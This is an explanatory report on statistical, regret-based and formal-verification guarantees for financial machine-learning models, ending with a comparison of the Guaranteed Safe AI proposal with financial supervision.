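With 100 hedge sizes and 250 days, this is about $2.25m in the index example. The firm can restore the guarantee by aiming that far below its target, but its target is only $0.30m. It would need about 14,100 days, or 56 years, for the adjusted target to be positive. The paper also proves that the algorithm can't do much better in general, because the excess can shrink this slowly.

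Some problems have enough structure to avoid most of this penalty. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) bounds the excess by the tuning procedure's stability, which is roughly how much its results change when one case is removed from the data. The bound can be applied to a model that decides only the cases it is confident about. Suppose a lender uses such a model, sends the remaining loan applications to staff, and wants at most 5% of the automated decisions to be wrong. If it has 10,000 past cases ranked by confidence, and removing one moves the confidence cut-off by at most five places on average, the guaranteed error rate rises only to about 5.1%.

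The stability bound can be much tighter than the bound from Aldirawi and colleagues, but a firm normally has to estimate stability from its own data. The bound from Aldirawi and colleagues depends only on the number of settings, the number of days and the largest loss, so a supervisor can verify it more easily.

Aldirawi and colleagues also extend their result to distribution shift. The firm weights each calibration day by how much more likely such a day will be in future. If crisis days will be three times as common, each past crisis day gets a weight of three. The excess grows in proportion to the largest weight, so in the hedge example a largest weight of ten would make it about $22.5m, more than the firm's maximum possible loss of $20m. The firm must also know the weights in advance. Weighting can't account for kinds of days that are missing from the data, a weakness it shares with relative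 entropy.

### Coverage in calm and volatile markets

Exchangeability describes financial markets poorly, because volatile days cluster and conditions change. *Proxy-Reliance Control in Conformal Recalibration of One-Sided Value-at-Risk* (2026) calls such changes "intrinsic rather than exceptional" in finance. Researchers have therefore developed methods that adjust as errors occur.

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, change the error rate that the method aims for after each day:

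αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ × (α − errorₜ)

Here α is the desired rate of exceptions, αₜ is the rate used on day *t*, γ is the step size, and errorₜ is 1 after an exception and 0 otherwise. Each exception makes the next forecast more cautious, and each day without one makes it slightly less cautious. Over a long enough period, the actual rate of exceptions approaches α whatever the market does.

With a 1% target and the step size of 0.005 that Gibbs and Candès used, the formula guarantees an exception rate within one percentage point of the target only after about 19,900 trading days, or 80 years. The method can also meet its target by forecasting losses that are far too high. If the first three days all bring exceptions, αₜ falls below zero and the loss forecast becomes infinite for about 97 days. A firm with a hard limit could replace infinity with its $20m bound, but the forecast would still be useless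 for setting capital.

In practice, the method does much better than it guarantees. Gibbs and Candès tested it on the volatility of 12 stocks with a target coverage of 90%. A fixed method clearly failed on four of them, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 crisis, while the adaptive one stayed close to the target on all 12. But they averaged coverage over two-year windows, which could hide a very bad month.

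Schmitt (2026), in *Taming Tail Risk in Financial Markets*, separated calm days from volatile ones. The study tested 99% VaR forecasts for the US stock market on 1,751 trading days from 2018 to 2024, including the crash of March 2020. One forecaster used losses from the past 500 days, and another was a learned model, an ensemble of decision trees. Before any correction, losses exceeded the learned model's forecasts on 4.05% of days, compared with 1.83% for the 500-day method.

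Schmitt then added conformal corrections to both. The fixed correction weighted all recent days equally, and the feedback correction used Gibbs and Candès's method. Schmitt's own correction gave more weight to recent days and to days when volatility was similar to today's. The last column gives the average VaR for a $100m position.

| Forecaster and correction | Exceptions, all days | Calmest fifth of days | Most volatile fifth | Average VaR |
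|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past losses, fixed | 1.71% | 1.71% | 3.14% | $4.30m |
| Past losses, feedback | 1.48% | 1.71% | 2.29% | $4.57m |
| Past losses, similar days | 0.63% | 1.42% | 0.86% | $5.21m |
| Decision trees, fixed | 0.91% | 1.42% | 1.14% | $3.72m |
| Decision trees, feedback | 1.14% | 1.71% | 1.14% | $3.79m |
| Decision trees, similar days | 0.80% | 1.14% | 1.14% | $3.13m |

The corrections fixed most of the learned model's error but raised its average VaR from $1.98m to at least $3.13m. For the simple forecaster, feedback left too many exceptions in volatile markets because it reacts only after losses exceed the forecast. Weighting similar days worked better in those markets but required a higher VaR.

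Each fifth contains only about 350 days, so 2.29% is eight exceptions and 0.86% is three. Schmitt found a similar difference across 16 US share portfolios, which is some reassurance, but those portfolios all fell in the same crashes. The corrections also didn't stop the simple forecaster's exceptions from clustering. The experiment is good evidence that a conformal correction improves a VaR model, but it covered only one-day losses on easily traded shares.

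### Training data can't date the next crisis

Weighting similar days helps once a crisis has begun. To guarantee next year's losses, a firm would have to know how much of next year will be a crisis. Poudel (2026), in *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift*, models the market as switching at random between a calm state and a crisis state. The change in a model's average loss is then exactly:

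(future crisis share − training crisis share) × (average crisis loss − average calm loss)

Suppose the index model loses an average of $0.4m on calm days and $1.0m on crisis days, again counting gains as zero. If crisis days made up 10% of the training data but make up 40% of next year's days, the average daily loss rises by $0.18m. The firm can estimate both averages if its data contain enough crisis days, but the future share of crisis days depends on the market rather than the model.

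Poudel tested the idea on ten share indices from North America, Europe and Asia from 2000 to 2025. Poudel trained five types of model, from logistic regression to a small neural network, to predict whether an index would rise or fall the next day. Each model was trained on eight years of data and tested on the next two, which gave 84 test periods in total.

The penalty from Poudel's formula had a correlation of 0.73 with the change in the models' error rates when the formula used the actual crisis share of each test period. When it used only the training data, the correlation fell to 0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero. Although a classifier could tell calm days from crisis days with about 96% accuracy, the models had almost no information about when the next crisis would come.

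The 0.73 is less impressive than it looks, because Poudel calculated the change in error from the same shares of crisis days that went into the penalty. The 0.08 may also be too pessimistic, because the training-only estimate used the chance of moving from calm to crisis on a single day, which is a poor guide to the share of crisis days over two years. A better forecast might help somewhat, but crises are so rare that eight years of data will often contain only one or two. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) makes the related point that, in models that rank stocks, uncertainty about individual predictions doesn't reliably reveal that the market has changed.

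Persistent states also reduce how much a firm can learn from the data it already has. Suppose the market has a 1% chance each day of moving from calm to crisis and a 4% chance of moving back. Under Poudel's method, 2,000 days (eight years) of data contain only about ten blocks that can safely count as independent. With ten independent observations, Hoeffding's margin would be about $9.6m.

If the training data contain no crisis, more such data can't help. Two markets could behave identically in calm periods but differ in a crisis, with falls continuing the next day in one and reversing in the other. A model trained only on calm days can't distinguish them, so any strategy it learns will do badly in at least one. Poudel proves that the resulting excess error doesn't shrink however many calm days are in the training data.

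### Guarantees without probability

Regret bounds avoid the problem of forecasting crises because they do not depend on any assumption about how likely events are. They compare a learner's results with those of a benchmark, usually the best fixed strategy in hindsight. The difference is the learner's regret.

*Universal Portfolios* (Cover, 1996) used as its benchmark constant rebalanced portfolios, which return to the same proportions every day, for example 55% in one share and 45% in another. Cover's method in effect divides the starting money equally among all possible proportions and lets each part grow or shrink. The overall portfolio is the average of all the proportions, weighted by the wealth each has earned so far, so successful proportions gradually dominate.

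Cover tried the method on two volatile shares, Iroquois Brands and Kin Ark, over 22 years. Their prices rose by factors of 8.9 and 4.1. The best fixed mix of the two would have multiplied an investor's money by 73.6, and the universal portfolio multiplied it by 38.7 without knowing future prices. The example favours the method because Cover chose the shares for their volatility and ignored trading costs. With IBM and Coca-Cola, the method barely beat the shares themselves. Later work extended the guarantee to include trading costs, according to *An Introduction To Regret Minimization In Algorithmic Trading* (2021).

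Cover and Ordentlich (1996), in *Universal Portfolios with Side Information*, proved a bound for every possible sequence of prices, including crashes. For *m* assets over *n* days, a version of the method satisfies:

Best fixed mix's wealth ÷ universal portfolio's wealth ≤ 2 × (*n* + 1)^((*m* − 1) ÷ 2)

With two assets over 250 days, the right-hand side is about 32, so the investor is sure to end the year with at least 1/32 of the wealth the best fixed mix would have produced. Over 22 years the right-hand side grows only to about 148, so the gap between the investor's daily growth rate and that of the best mix becomes small. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) uses the same kind of bound to control the rate of forecasting errors, by treating each error as the outcome of a bet.

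These guarantees are possible only against a modest benchmark. According to *Efficient and Near-Optimal Online Portfolio Selection* (2022), an investor can fall behind the best changing sequence of portfolios by a constant factor every day, and with two assets that factor can be two.

A regret bound does not limit losses, because the benchmark can lose too. If two shares both fall by 0.28% every day for a year, every mix of them loses about half its value. The universal portfolio loses the same amount as the best mix, so it has no regret.

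Adding cash to the available assets improves the benchmark, since an investor who held only cash would lose nothing. But with cash and one share over 250 days, the bound still allows the universal portfolio to lose about 97% of its value. A cruder method gives a better guarantee. If the investor keeps half the money in cash, gives the other half to a learned model that can't borrow, and never moves money between them, the cash alone ensures that the total loss can't exceed half.

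Regret bounds are just as loose for the index example. Suppose a learner spreads its daily position over ten trading rules, one of which is to hold nothing, and shifts weight towards the rules that have done best. Daily results range from a $20m loss to a $20m gain. For a standard method of this kind, the total loss over *T* days exceeds that of the best of *N* rules by at most:

$40m × √(*T* × ln *N* ÷ 2)

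Over 250 days with ten rules, that is about $679m. Since holding no position loses no money, the learner can't lose more than $679m in the year. The rule described earlier, which shrinks the permitted position as losses accumulate, caps the total loss at $30m under the same assumption about daily moves and doesn't require the model to learn anything.

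## What can be proved about a trained model?

Formal verification uses a learned model's parameters, which stay fixed after training, to calculate what the model can output for every input in a stated set. Statistical guarantees and regret bounds instead treat the model as a black box. Formal verification needs no record of past performance, so a firm can do it as soon as training ends.

Nobody can prove that a credit model is right about who will default, because there is no formula for the right answer. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, makes the same point about recognising cats in photographs, but argues that narrower properties are still worth proving. In finance, these could include that a position stays within a maximum, that a credit score never falls as income rises, or that a lending decision doesn't depend on gender. Current tools can often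 prove or disprove such properties in seconds or minutes for networks with a few hundred neurons.

### Bounding the output over a range of inputs

Consider a tiny network with one input *x*, which can be anything from 0 to 1, and this output:

*f*(*x*) = max(0, *x*) − max(0, *x* − 0.5)

The two terms, neuron A and neuron B, are ReLUs, a common type of neuron that passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. The output sets a trading position as a share of $100m, so 0.3 means $30m long.

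Interval propagation is the simplest way to bound the output. It carries the lowest and highest possible values through the network one step at a time. Neuron A outputs a value between 0 and 1. Neuron B receives a value between −0.5 and 0.5, so it outputs a value between 0 and 0.5. The difference A − B is therefore at least 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 and at most 1 − 0 = 1.

This bound is correct but too wide, because the calculation does not account for both neurons depending on the same *x*. The output could reach −0.5 only if *x* were 0 for neuron A and 1 for neuron B.

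Linear relaxation keeps track of *x*. If a ReLU's input *h* lies between a negative number *l* and a positive number *u*, its output lies between two straight lines:

α × *h* ≤ max(0, *h*) ≤ *u* × (*h* − *l*) ÷ (*u* − *l*)

The lower line is valid for any α from 0 to 1. For neuron B, *h* is *x* − 0.5, *l* is −0.5 and *u* is 0.5, so the upper line is 0.5*x*. The network's output is therefore at least *x* − 0.5*x*, which is never negative, and at most *x* − α(*x* − 0.5). This upper bound reaches 1 when α is 0, but is 0.5 for every *x* when α is 1.

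| Method | Proved range of output | Largest position | Largest loss if the index moves by at most 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −0.5 to 1 | $100m | $20m |
| Linear relaxation, α = 0 | 0 to 1 | $100m | $20m |
| Linear relaxation, α = 1 | 0 to 0.5 | $50m | $10m |
| Splitting at *x* = 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | $50m | $10m |

The results in the last two rows halve the loss bound that the firm would get from a $100m position limit alone. They also prove that the model never takes a short position.

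### Splitting the problem into cases

In a deeper network, straight lines rarely give the exact answer, so a verifier divides the problem into cases. In the tiny network, neuron B switches on at *x* = 0.5. Below that point, it outputs 0 and the network outputs *x*, which is at most 0.5. Above it, the network outputs *x* − (*x* − 0.5) = 0.5. The two cases cover every input, so the network's exact output range is 0 to 0.5.

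Keeping the expressions in *x* gives a tighter bound. With plain intervals, a piece of width *w* in the upper half gives a range of 0.5 − *w* to 0.5 + *w*. A verifier would then need 50 pieces to prove a maximum of 0.51, and it could never prove 0.5.

Modern verifiers combine bounding and splitting in a method known as branch and bound, which Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, and other researchers describe in roughly these steps:

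1. Calculate bounds on the output for the whole input set.
2. If the bounds prove the property, stop. If some input violates it, report that input as a counterexample and stop.
3. Otherwise, split the problem in two, either by dividing the range of an input or by treating one neuron as on in one case and off in the other.
4. Repeat for each case until the verifier has proved them all, found a counterexample or run out of time.

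Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, call a verifier sound if it never reports a proof of a false property, and complete if it never answers "unknown" when given enough time. Interval propagation alone is sound but incomplete, and adding the right kind of splitting makes it complete.

Verification can take a very long time. A network with 300 neurons could have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off neurons, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. A verifier avoids checking most of them because good bounds often settle a huge group of cases at once. In *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) noticed that bounds usually improve each time the cases are split, so their tool makes several splits at once and goes back if it has made more than it needed. This cut average verification time by 17–30% on 500 image-recognition problems.

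### Tree ensembles

Many credit models are ensembles of decision trees. A tree divides the possible inputs into boxes, one for each leaf, and gives the same output everywhere in a box. If an ensemble adds up its trees' outputs, the total can't exceed the sum of each tree's highest leaf value, even in conditions no borrower has ever faced. But this simple bound can be loose, because one borrower may not be able to reach all those leaves.

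Suppose a lender estimates default rates by adding two trees. Tree A contributes 6 percentage points if the borrower's income is below $30,000 and 2 points otherwise. Tree B contributes 1 point if income is below $50,000 and 3 points otherwise. The highest leaves add up to 9%, but nobody earns both less than $30,000 and at least $50,000. Splitting at the two thresholds gives the exact estimates:

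| Income | Tree A | Tree B | Estimated default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below $30,000 | 6% | 1% | 7% |
| $30,000 to $49,999 | 2% | 1% | 3% |
| $50,000 or more | 2% | 3% | 5% |

The true maximum is 7%. The table also shows that the estimate jumps from 3% to 5% when income reaches $50,000, a fault that a reviewer would probably reject.

With one input, the number of cases is one more than the number of thresholds. With ten inputs and 50 thresholds for each, there are about 10¹⁷ cases, so a verifier has to bound large groups of them together, as it does for neural networks. In the worst case, exact verification is intractable for both kinds of model.

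### Monotonicity and slope

A credit score is monotonic in income if a higher income never lowers the score when everything else stays the same. Checking this property means comparing two applicants, so the usual method is to join two copies of the network. The verifier gives both copies the same inputs except income, requires the second income to be at least as high as the first, and searches for a pair in which the second score is lower.

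If *x* is income and the tiny network's output is a credit score, the score rises until *x* reaches 0.5 and then stays level, so the network passes. With a weight of 1.2 instead of 1 on neuron B, the score would fall from 0.48 at *x* = 0.6 to 0.42 at *x* = 0.9, and the verifier would report those two incomes as a counterexample.

A lender can also build monotonicity into the model. Common software for training tree ensembles can require that no tree's default estimate rises with income, so their sum can't rise either. Tree B in the example would break that rule. Imposing the rule during training is usually better than searching for violations afterwards, though it may make the model somewhat less accurate.

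A slope bound is a similar property of pairs of inputs. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, express it as a limit *K* for every pair:

|*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′)| ÷ distance(*x*, *x*′) ≤ *K*

A crude method multiplies the sizes of the weights along each path through the network and adds the results, which gives a *K* of 2 for the tiny network. Splitting into cases shows that the slope is 1 below *x* = 0.5 and 0 above it, so the smallest valid *K* is 1, or $100m of position per unit of input. The loss bound based on transport distance requires a value for *K*. A tree ensemble has no finite *K*, because its output jumps at each threshold. In the example, one extra dollar of income can add two percentage points to the estimated default rate.

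### Fairness proofs on credit data

Researchers have tested fairness proofs on real credit records, mostly the German Credit dataset, which describes 1,000 loan applicants and labels each as a good or bad risk. A network meets the simplest fairness property if changing only a protected trait, such as the applicant's gender, never changes the decision.

Athavale and colleagues trained networks with up to 50 neurons. On German Credit, their tool proved this property for gender in 10 seconds and for age in 11 seconds. For a network that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend, the tool found pairs that differed in ethnicity and received different predictions. It could prove the property only for predictions made with more than 99.9% confidence, and that proof took 171 minutes.

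The German Credit network was right 71% of the time. About 70% of the applicants in the data were good risks, so a lender that approved everyone would be right almost as often and would also pass any test of equal treatment. A fairness proof is therefore worth little without evidence that the model distinguishes good borrowers from bad ones.

Khedr and Shoukry (2022), in *CertiFair*, measured how much accuracy a lender gives up for provable fairness. They divided the possible applicants into groups with the same categorical details, such as type of employment, and counted the groups for which they could prove fairness. They also used a stricter property, which required the same decision for applicants with slightly different numbers. An ordinary network with two layers of 30 neurons passed for only 8.6% of the groups. Adding a penalty for unfairness to the training raised the share to 95.1%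 and lowered accuracy from 75.3% to 73.0%. The new network approved 72% of applicants, compared with 79% before, so it had not become fair by approving everyone. A stronger penalty raised the share to 100% but cut accuracy to 66.3%, less than approving everyone would achieve.

A model can be fair to people similar to those in its data without being fair to all possible people. On US census data, one network treated everyone similar to a person in the data fairly, but it passed the fairness check for only 66% of all possible groups. The difference matters under distribution shift because new borrowers may be unlike the old ones.

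A lender can satisfy the simplest fairness property by removing gender from the inputs, even if other inputs, such as occupation, reveal it. Demographic parity instead compares approval rates between groups, and often requires the lower rate to be at least 80% of the higher. Boetius and colleagues prove bounds on such rates, and their tool solved problems in under a minute that an older tool could not solve in 15 minutes. But the proof depends on an assumed probability distribution of applicants, so it may no longer apply if the mix of applicants changes. For example, a network that approves 50% of women and 60% of men passes, with a ratio of 83%. If the mix changes and the network approves only 45% of women and still 60% of men, the ratio falls to 75% and the network fails, even though its parameters are unchanged.

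### How large a network can current tools verify?

An annual competition gives verifiers the same questions on comparable hardware. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 94% of the questions in the main track (3,164 of 3,373). It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182. Time limits averaged about 2 minutes 20 seconds per question, and the tool ran on a rented machine with one graphics processor.

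| What the networks do | Parameters | Inputs | Questions | Share settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advise aircraft on avoiding collisions | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
| Predict how long an aircraft part will last | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 62 | 100% |
| Generate road images and estimate distances | 0.5m–68m | 5 | 21 | 95% |
| Classify small images, with very short time limits | 0.6m–1.1m | 784–3,072 | 180 | 84% |
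| Classify small images into 100 types | 2.5m–3.8m | 3,072 | 200 | 80% |

The collision-avoidance networks have 300 neurons each. When researchers first posed these questions in 2017, some took days to answer, and the checks on others never finished. Three tools can now settle all 186, given less than two minutes for each. The networks that predict the life of aircraft parts are probably the closest to credit models, since they take a list of measurements and produce one number. The questions about these networks included monotonicity, but only for changes of 5–20% around particular examples.

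The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Networks with up to 68m parameters were mostly manageable when only five inputs could vary, while smaller networks with thousands of inputs were harder to verify. The competition's largest network, an image classifier, has 138m parameters. Large language models have many billions, and their intended behaviour is also much harder to specify.

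A firm can sometimes verify a small model that works with a language model. One set of questions in the competition concerns classifiers with a single layer of 128 neurons, whose input is a language model's representation of a sentence as 30 numbers. A lender could verify the small network that makes a loan decision in the same way, but the proof would not cover the language model that supplies its inputs.

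Verifiers can also give wrong answers. The judges recorded one incorrect or unsupported answer from α,β-CROWN and 94 from NeuralSAT, which came fourth. The organisers hope eventually to require each tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check. A supervisor could then trust a small checker instead of a large, complicated verifier.

Vibecheck, the second-place tool, settled 3,108 questions with no recorded errors. Two researchers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. Firms may therefore find it increasingly easy to get a second verifier and compare its answers with the first.

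### What a failed attack doesn't prove

An attack searches for a harmful input. A common method starts from a real case, calculates which small change to each of its values would increase the model's error, makes those changes, and repeats, staying within a permitted range. If the attack succeeds, the worst case is at least as bad as the example it found. A verifier shows that the worst case is no worse than some figure.

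Suppose an attack on a trading network finds an input that produces a $57m position, and a verifier proves that no input produces more than $60m. If the index moves by at most 20%, the worst loss is between $11.4m and $12m. Without the proof, the worst position might still be $100m, even if the attack found nothing above $57m.

Proving a property can be much harder than finding a counterexample. In the competition, a deliberately simple tool called SuperSimple ran a standard attack and then calculated bounds without splitting into cases. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, 27% as many.

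Most published tests of financial models use attacks alone. In *Conditional Adversarial Fragility in Financial Machine Learning under Macroeconomic Stress*, Baviskar (2025) trained two tree ensembles on loans that the US online lender Lending Club made in 2014 and 2015, one on loans from calm markets and the other on loans from volatile markets. Baviskar then attacked each model on 2,000 test loans and measured its ranking accuracy, which is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. The attack reduced this accuracy by 0.045 for the calm-market model and 0.088 for the volatile-market model.

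Before the attack, both models had a perfect ranking accuracy of 1.0000, which is a warning sign because real credit models make mistakes. Lending Club's public files include details recorded after a loan goes bad, such as money recovered from the borrower, so the models may have seen the outcome they were meant to predict. The comparison also used two different models, so the gap may reflect training differences rather than market stress. By other measures, the calm model did slightly worse. The attack raised its expected loss per loan by $334, compared with $320 for the stressed model.

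The attack was probably weak too. It chose its changes by moving each input by 0.0001 and measuring the effect on the model's output. A tree ensemble's output changes only at thresholds, so a move that small usually has no effect and gives the attack no direction to follow. The results show that the worst case for these two models is at least this bad, but they are poor evidence that stress makes credit models easier to attack.

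*Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (Baviskar, 2025), a companion study with a more believable baseline, reports an attack on a credit-default network with 192 hidden neurons. Ranking accuracy fell from 0.735 to 0.658, and the portfolio's expected loss rose by about 5%. With changes twice as large, accuracy fell to about 0.56, not much better than guessing. This network has fewer neurons than the collision-avoidance networks, and a verifier could try to bound the highest and lowest score each borrower might receive within the permitted changes. Those bounds would give a minimum ranking accuracy under any attack of that size.

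The same combination can help a lender judge how easy a model is to cheat. Suppose an attack finds that an applicant can turn a rejection into an approval by understating debts by 6%, and a verifier proves that understating them by less than 4% never works. The smallest understatement that works is between 4% and 6%. If the lender's checks reliably catch errors of 3% or more, this applicant can't get a loan by understating debts.

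### Retraining, bad inputs and the market

A proof about a trained model depends on its exact parameters, so it no longer applies after retraining. If the weight on neuron B in the tiny network changes from 1 to 0.9, the highest output for *x* between 0 and 1 rises from 0.5 to 0.55. The largest position rises to $55m and the loss bound to $11m, so the old bound is false.

Updating the model is less of a problem for a proof than for a track record, because the firm can run the verifier again before it uses the new version. If the proof fails or takes too long, the firm can keep the old version or impose a tighter limit outside the model. For a small network, it makes sense to require a successful proof before releasing each version.

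The proof covers only inputs between 0 and 1, so other software has to reject or correct inputs outside that range. If a faulty data feed sends the retrained network an *x* of 3, the output is 0.75 and the position is $75m, even though the proof is correct. The proof also has to match the program that the firm runs. Many verifiers use exact numbers, while computers round them, so a property that holds by a tiny margin in the proof can fail when the program runs. Leaving a margin of $1m in a position limit would usually make rounding irrelevant.

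No analysis of the network can establish how far the market will move. Even if the original tiny network provably never takes a position above $50m, the $10m loss bound fails when the index moves by more than 20% in a day, as it did in October 1987.

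## Would a formal safety proof satisfy a financial supervisor?

Some AI researchers want proofs to cover the world around a system as well as its outputs. Such a proof would show that the system is safe relative to a mathematical model of that world. One of these researchers wants the law to require proven safety bounds of this kind for the most capable systems.

A financial supervisor could already accept a proof as evidence about a model or, more usefully, about the software that limits the model. Present rules would not let the proof replace capital. A proof about losses is only as reliable as the market model it uses, and supervisors assume that such models are wrong and want money available when they are.

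### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The most developed proposal comes from Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They argue that tests can miss dangerous behaviour, so developers of safety-critical AI should have to provide a quantitative guarantee. It has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world.
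- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier shows that the system meets the specification, relative to the world model, and issues a certificate that other people can check.

In the index example, the world model could be that the index moves by at most 20% in a day, and the specification could be that the firm loses no more than $10m in a day. If the verifier proves that the network never takes a position above $50m, the specification holds under that world model.

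The guarantee need not be absolute. It can also be an upper limit on the probability of breaking the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide, from 0 to 5 for world models, 0 to 7 for specifications and 0 to 10 for verifiers. None of the eight applications they sketch is financial, but familiar financial controls fit roughly into their scales:

| Part | Level | What it means | Financial example |
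|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0 | Assumptions stay implicit in the training data | A neural network fitted to past prices |
| World model | 3 | Experts have fully audited a model of causes and effects | A stress-test model, at best |
| World model | 5 | The property holds in every possible world | A cap on the size of a position |
| Specification | 3 | People write down a few limited properties | A daily loss limit |
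| Specification | 7 | It covers everything people want, in every context | None |
| Verifier | 2 | Standard tests allow comparison between systems | The Basel backtest |
| Verifier | 5 | Automated attacks use the model's internal workings | An attack on a credit model |
| Verifier | 9 | The true chance of failure can't exceed the stated figure | A proved range for a network's output |

Dalrymple and colleagues want a verifier at level 8 or above on their scale for a strong guarantee. Verification of a small trading network can reach that level, but the world model can't meet a comparable standard. Proving a loss limit requires a world model, unlike proving a position cap, which holds whatever the market does. Dalrymple and colleagues list the world economy among the systems that people may be unable to model accurately by hand.

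They also give a simple way to allow for a faulty world model. If it is wrong with probability at most ε on each step, a system that the verifier has proved safe for *n* steps is really safe with probability of at least:

(1 − ε)^*n*

The S&P 500 and its forerunner have moved by more than 20% on one of roughly 25,000 trading days since 1928. Taken at face value, that frequency implies a 1% chance per year that the 20% assumption fails. If days are independent, the record rules out, with 99% confidence, only rates above about one day in 3,800, which would mean a 6% chance per year. To match the 99.9% one-year standard behind UK bank capital, ε would have to be below one in 250,000 days, and checking that would take about a thousand years of share prices, far more than exist.

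### Should the law require a bound?

MIT physicist Max Tegmark proposes in the talk *Provably Safe AI* that artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most tasks) should be illegal without quantitative safety bounds, just as companies can't sell a drug without figures on its side effects. Most credit and trading models would fall outside such a law, but a supervisor could set a similar condition for them.

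Tegmark's case relies on proofs being much easier to check than to find. An AI system could write a proof too long for anyone to read, but a checker of about 350 lines of code could still confirm it. Tegmark and a colleague also trained a small network to add binary numbers, automatically converted what it had learned into ordinary code, and proved that the code adds any two numbers correctly.

Lending, unlike addition, doesn't have a right answer for every input. The comparison with drugs also fits finance poorly, because a lender may see only one severe recession in a decade, while a drug trial can count side effects among thousands of patients in a few years. Traders also respond to the wording of a bound, whereas the wording of a drug's approval doesn't change how patients' bodies react to the drug.

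### Proofs get cheaper, assumptions don't

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded this approach since 2024 through Safeguarded AI, a £59m programme. The agency originally hoped to show AI working under mathematical guarantees in areas such as electricity grids, and to use those examples to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

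In November 2025 the agency dropped a planned competition to develop specialised AI for the programme. Dalrymple, who then ran the programme, wrote in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have many of the needed abilities. The agency moved the £18m to tools for writing and checking proofs. It later cancelled the second phase of its work on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's May 2026 thesis, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

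The agency is betting that AI will make proofs take much less work, and there is good evidence for this. Ammann's earlier *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* noted that AI systems had gone from solving 26% of a set of formal mathematics problems to solving 63% in a year, and they have improved greatly since. Vibecheck, a network verifier built by AI, is another sign of this progress.

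Making proofs easier to produce doesn't make their assumptions any truer. Ammann writes that as AI does more of the proving, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to examine. The thesis suggests that for some models, including macroeconomic ones, verifiers may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness.

A theorem about asset prices shows the difference. It states that a market offers no free profit exactly when some set of positive probabilities makes every asset's price equal its average future value, after allowing for interest. *Constructive Probability, Foundations and Numerical Analysis for mathematical finance and machine learning* (2026) includes a proof for one period and finitely many outcomes, written in Lean 4, a program that checks every step.

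Suppose there is no interest and a $100 share will be worth either $110 or $95 tomorrow. Probabilities of one-third and two-thirds make the average $100, so the price allows no risk-free profit. If the only outcomes were $110 and $100, no positive probabilities would give that average, and anyone could borrow $100 to buy the share with no risk of loss. A bank could use such a proof to show that its pricing model never offers customers a risk-free profit. But the proof covers only the listed outcomes, so it would remain valid even if the share fell to $60, which was not on the list.

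### Comparing the proposal with supervision

Each part of the proposal has a financial counterpart:

| Guaranteed safe AI | Financial supervision | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Risk-factor model and stress scenarios | Supervisors add a margin because they expect errors |
| Safety specification | Loss limit | A loss limit leaves out harm to customers and other firms |
| Verifier | Independent validation | Validators also question the assumptions |
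| Remaining risk | Capital | A certificate provides no money |

A verifier does only part of a validator's job. It can confirm that a $50m position and a 20% fall imply a $10m loss. A validator should also ask why the firm chose 20%, whether the position includes options, and whether anyone would buy the shares in a crash.

A specification can be flawed even when the arithmetic is right. A model that loses $9m on each of 250 trading days stays within a $10m daily limit but costs the firm $2.25bn over the year. Dalrymple and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. They would like society to choose specifications through collective deliberation. Financial supervisors already do some of this when they set capital standards and stress scenarios, though firms choose most of their own loss limits.

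The most serious difference is over capital. Dalrymple and colleagues allow for error by asking for world models that cover more than is likely to happen, but a supervisor also wants to know who pays if that isn't enough. Suppose a firm has a valid certificate for a maximum loss of $10m and exactly $10m of capital. If the index falls by 25%, the firm loses $12.5m and is insolvent. With 1.5 times as much capital, the ratio that Basel applies to a bank's modelled risk, it would survive a fall of up to 30%. The multiplier is crude, but it can protect the firm even if nobody knows what is wrong with the world model.

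### The objections, tried on two models

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while AI does harm in a world that nobody can describe completely. For example, engineers verified the onboard software of NASA's Perseverance rover but not its landing on Mars. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, argues that even after safety is proved relative to a world model, somebody still has to show that the world model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds likes formal verification but thinks its supporters promise too much.

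Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* accepts that every model of the world is imperfect, but argues that a model can be accurate without being exact. A model that puts a temperature below 50 degrees is right whether the true figure is 12 or 49. This is usually called sound overapproximation. Dalrymple and colleagues add that every approach to safety relies on assumptions, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

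For the trading model, this reply is fairly good, because everyone can see what they are assuming. "The index moves by at most 20%" is an overapproximation, and the firm can widen it to 30%, knowing that this raises the loss bound on a $50m position from $10m to $15m.

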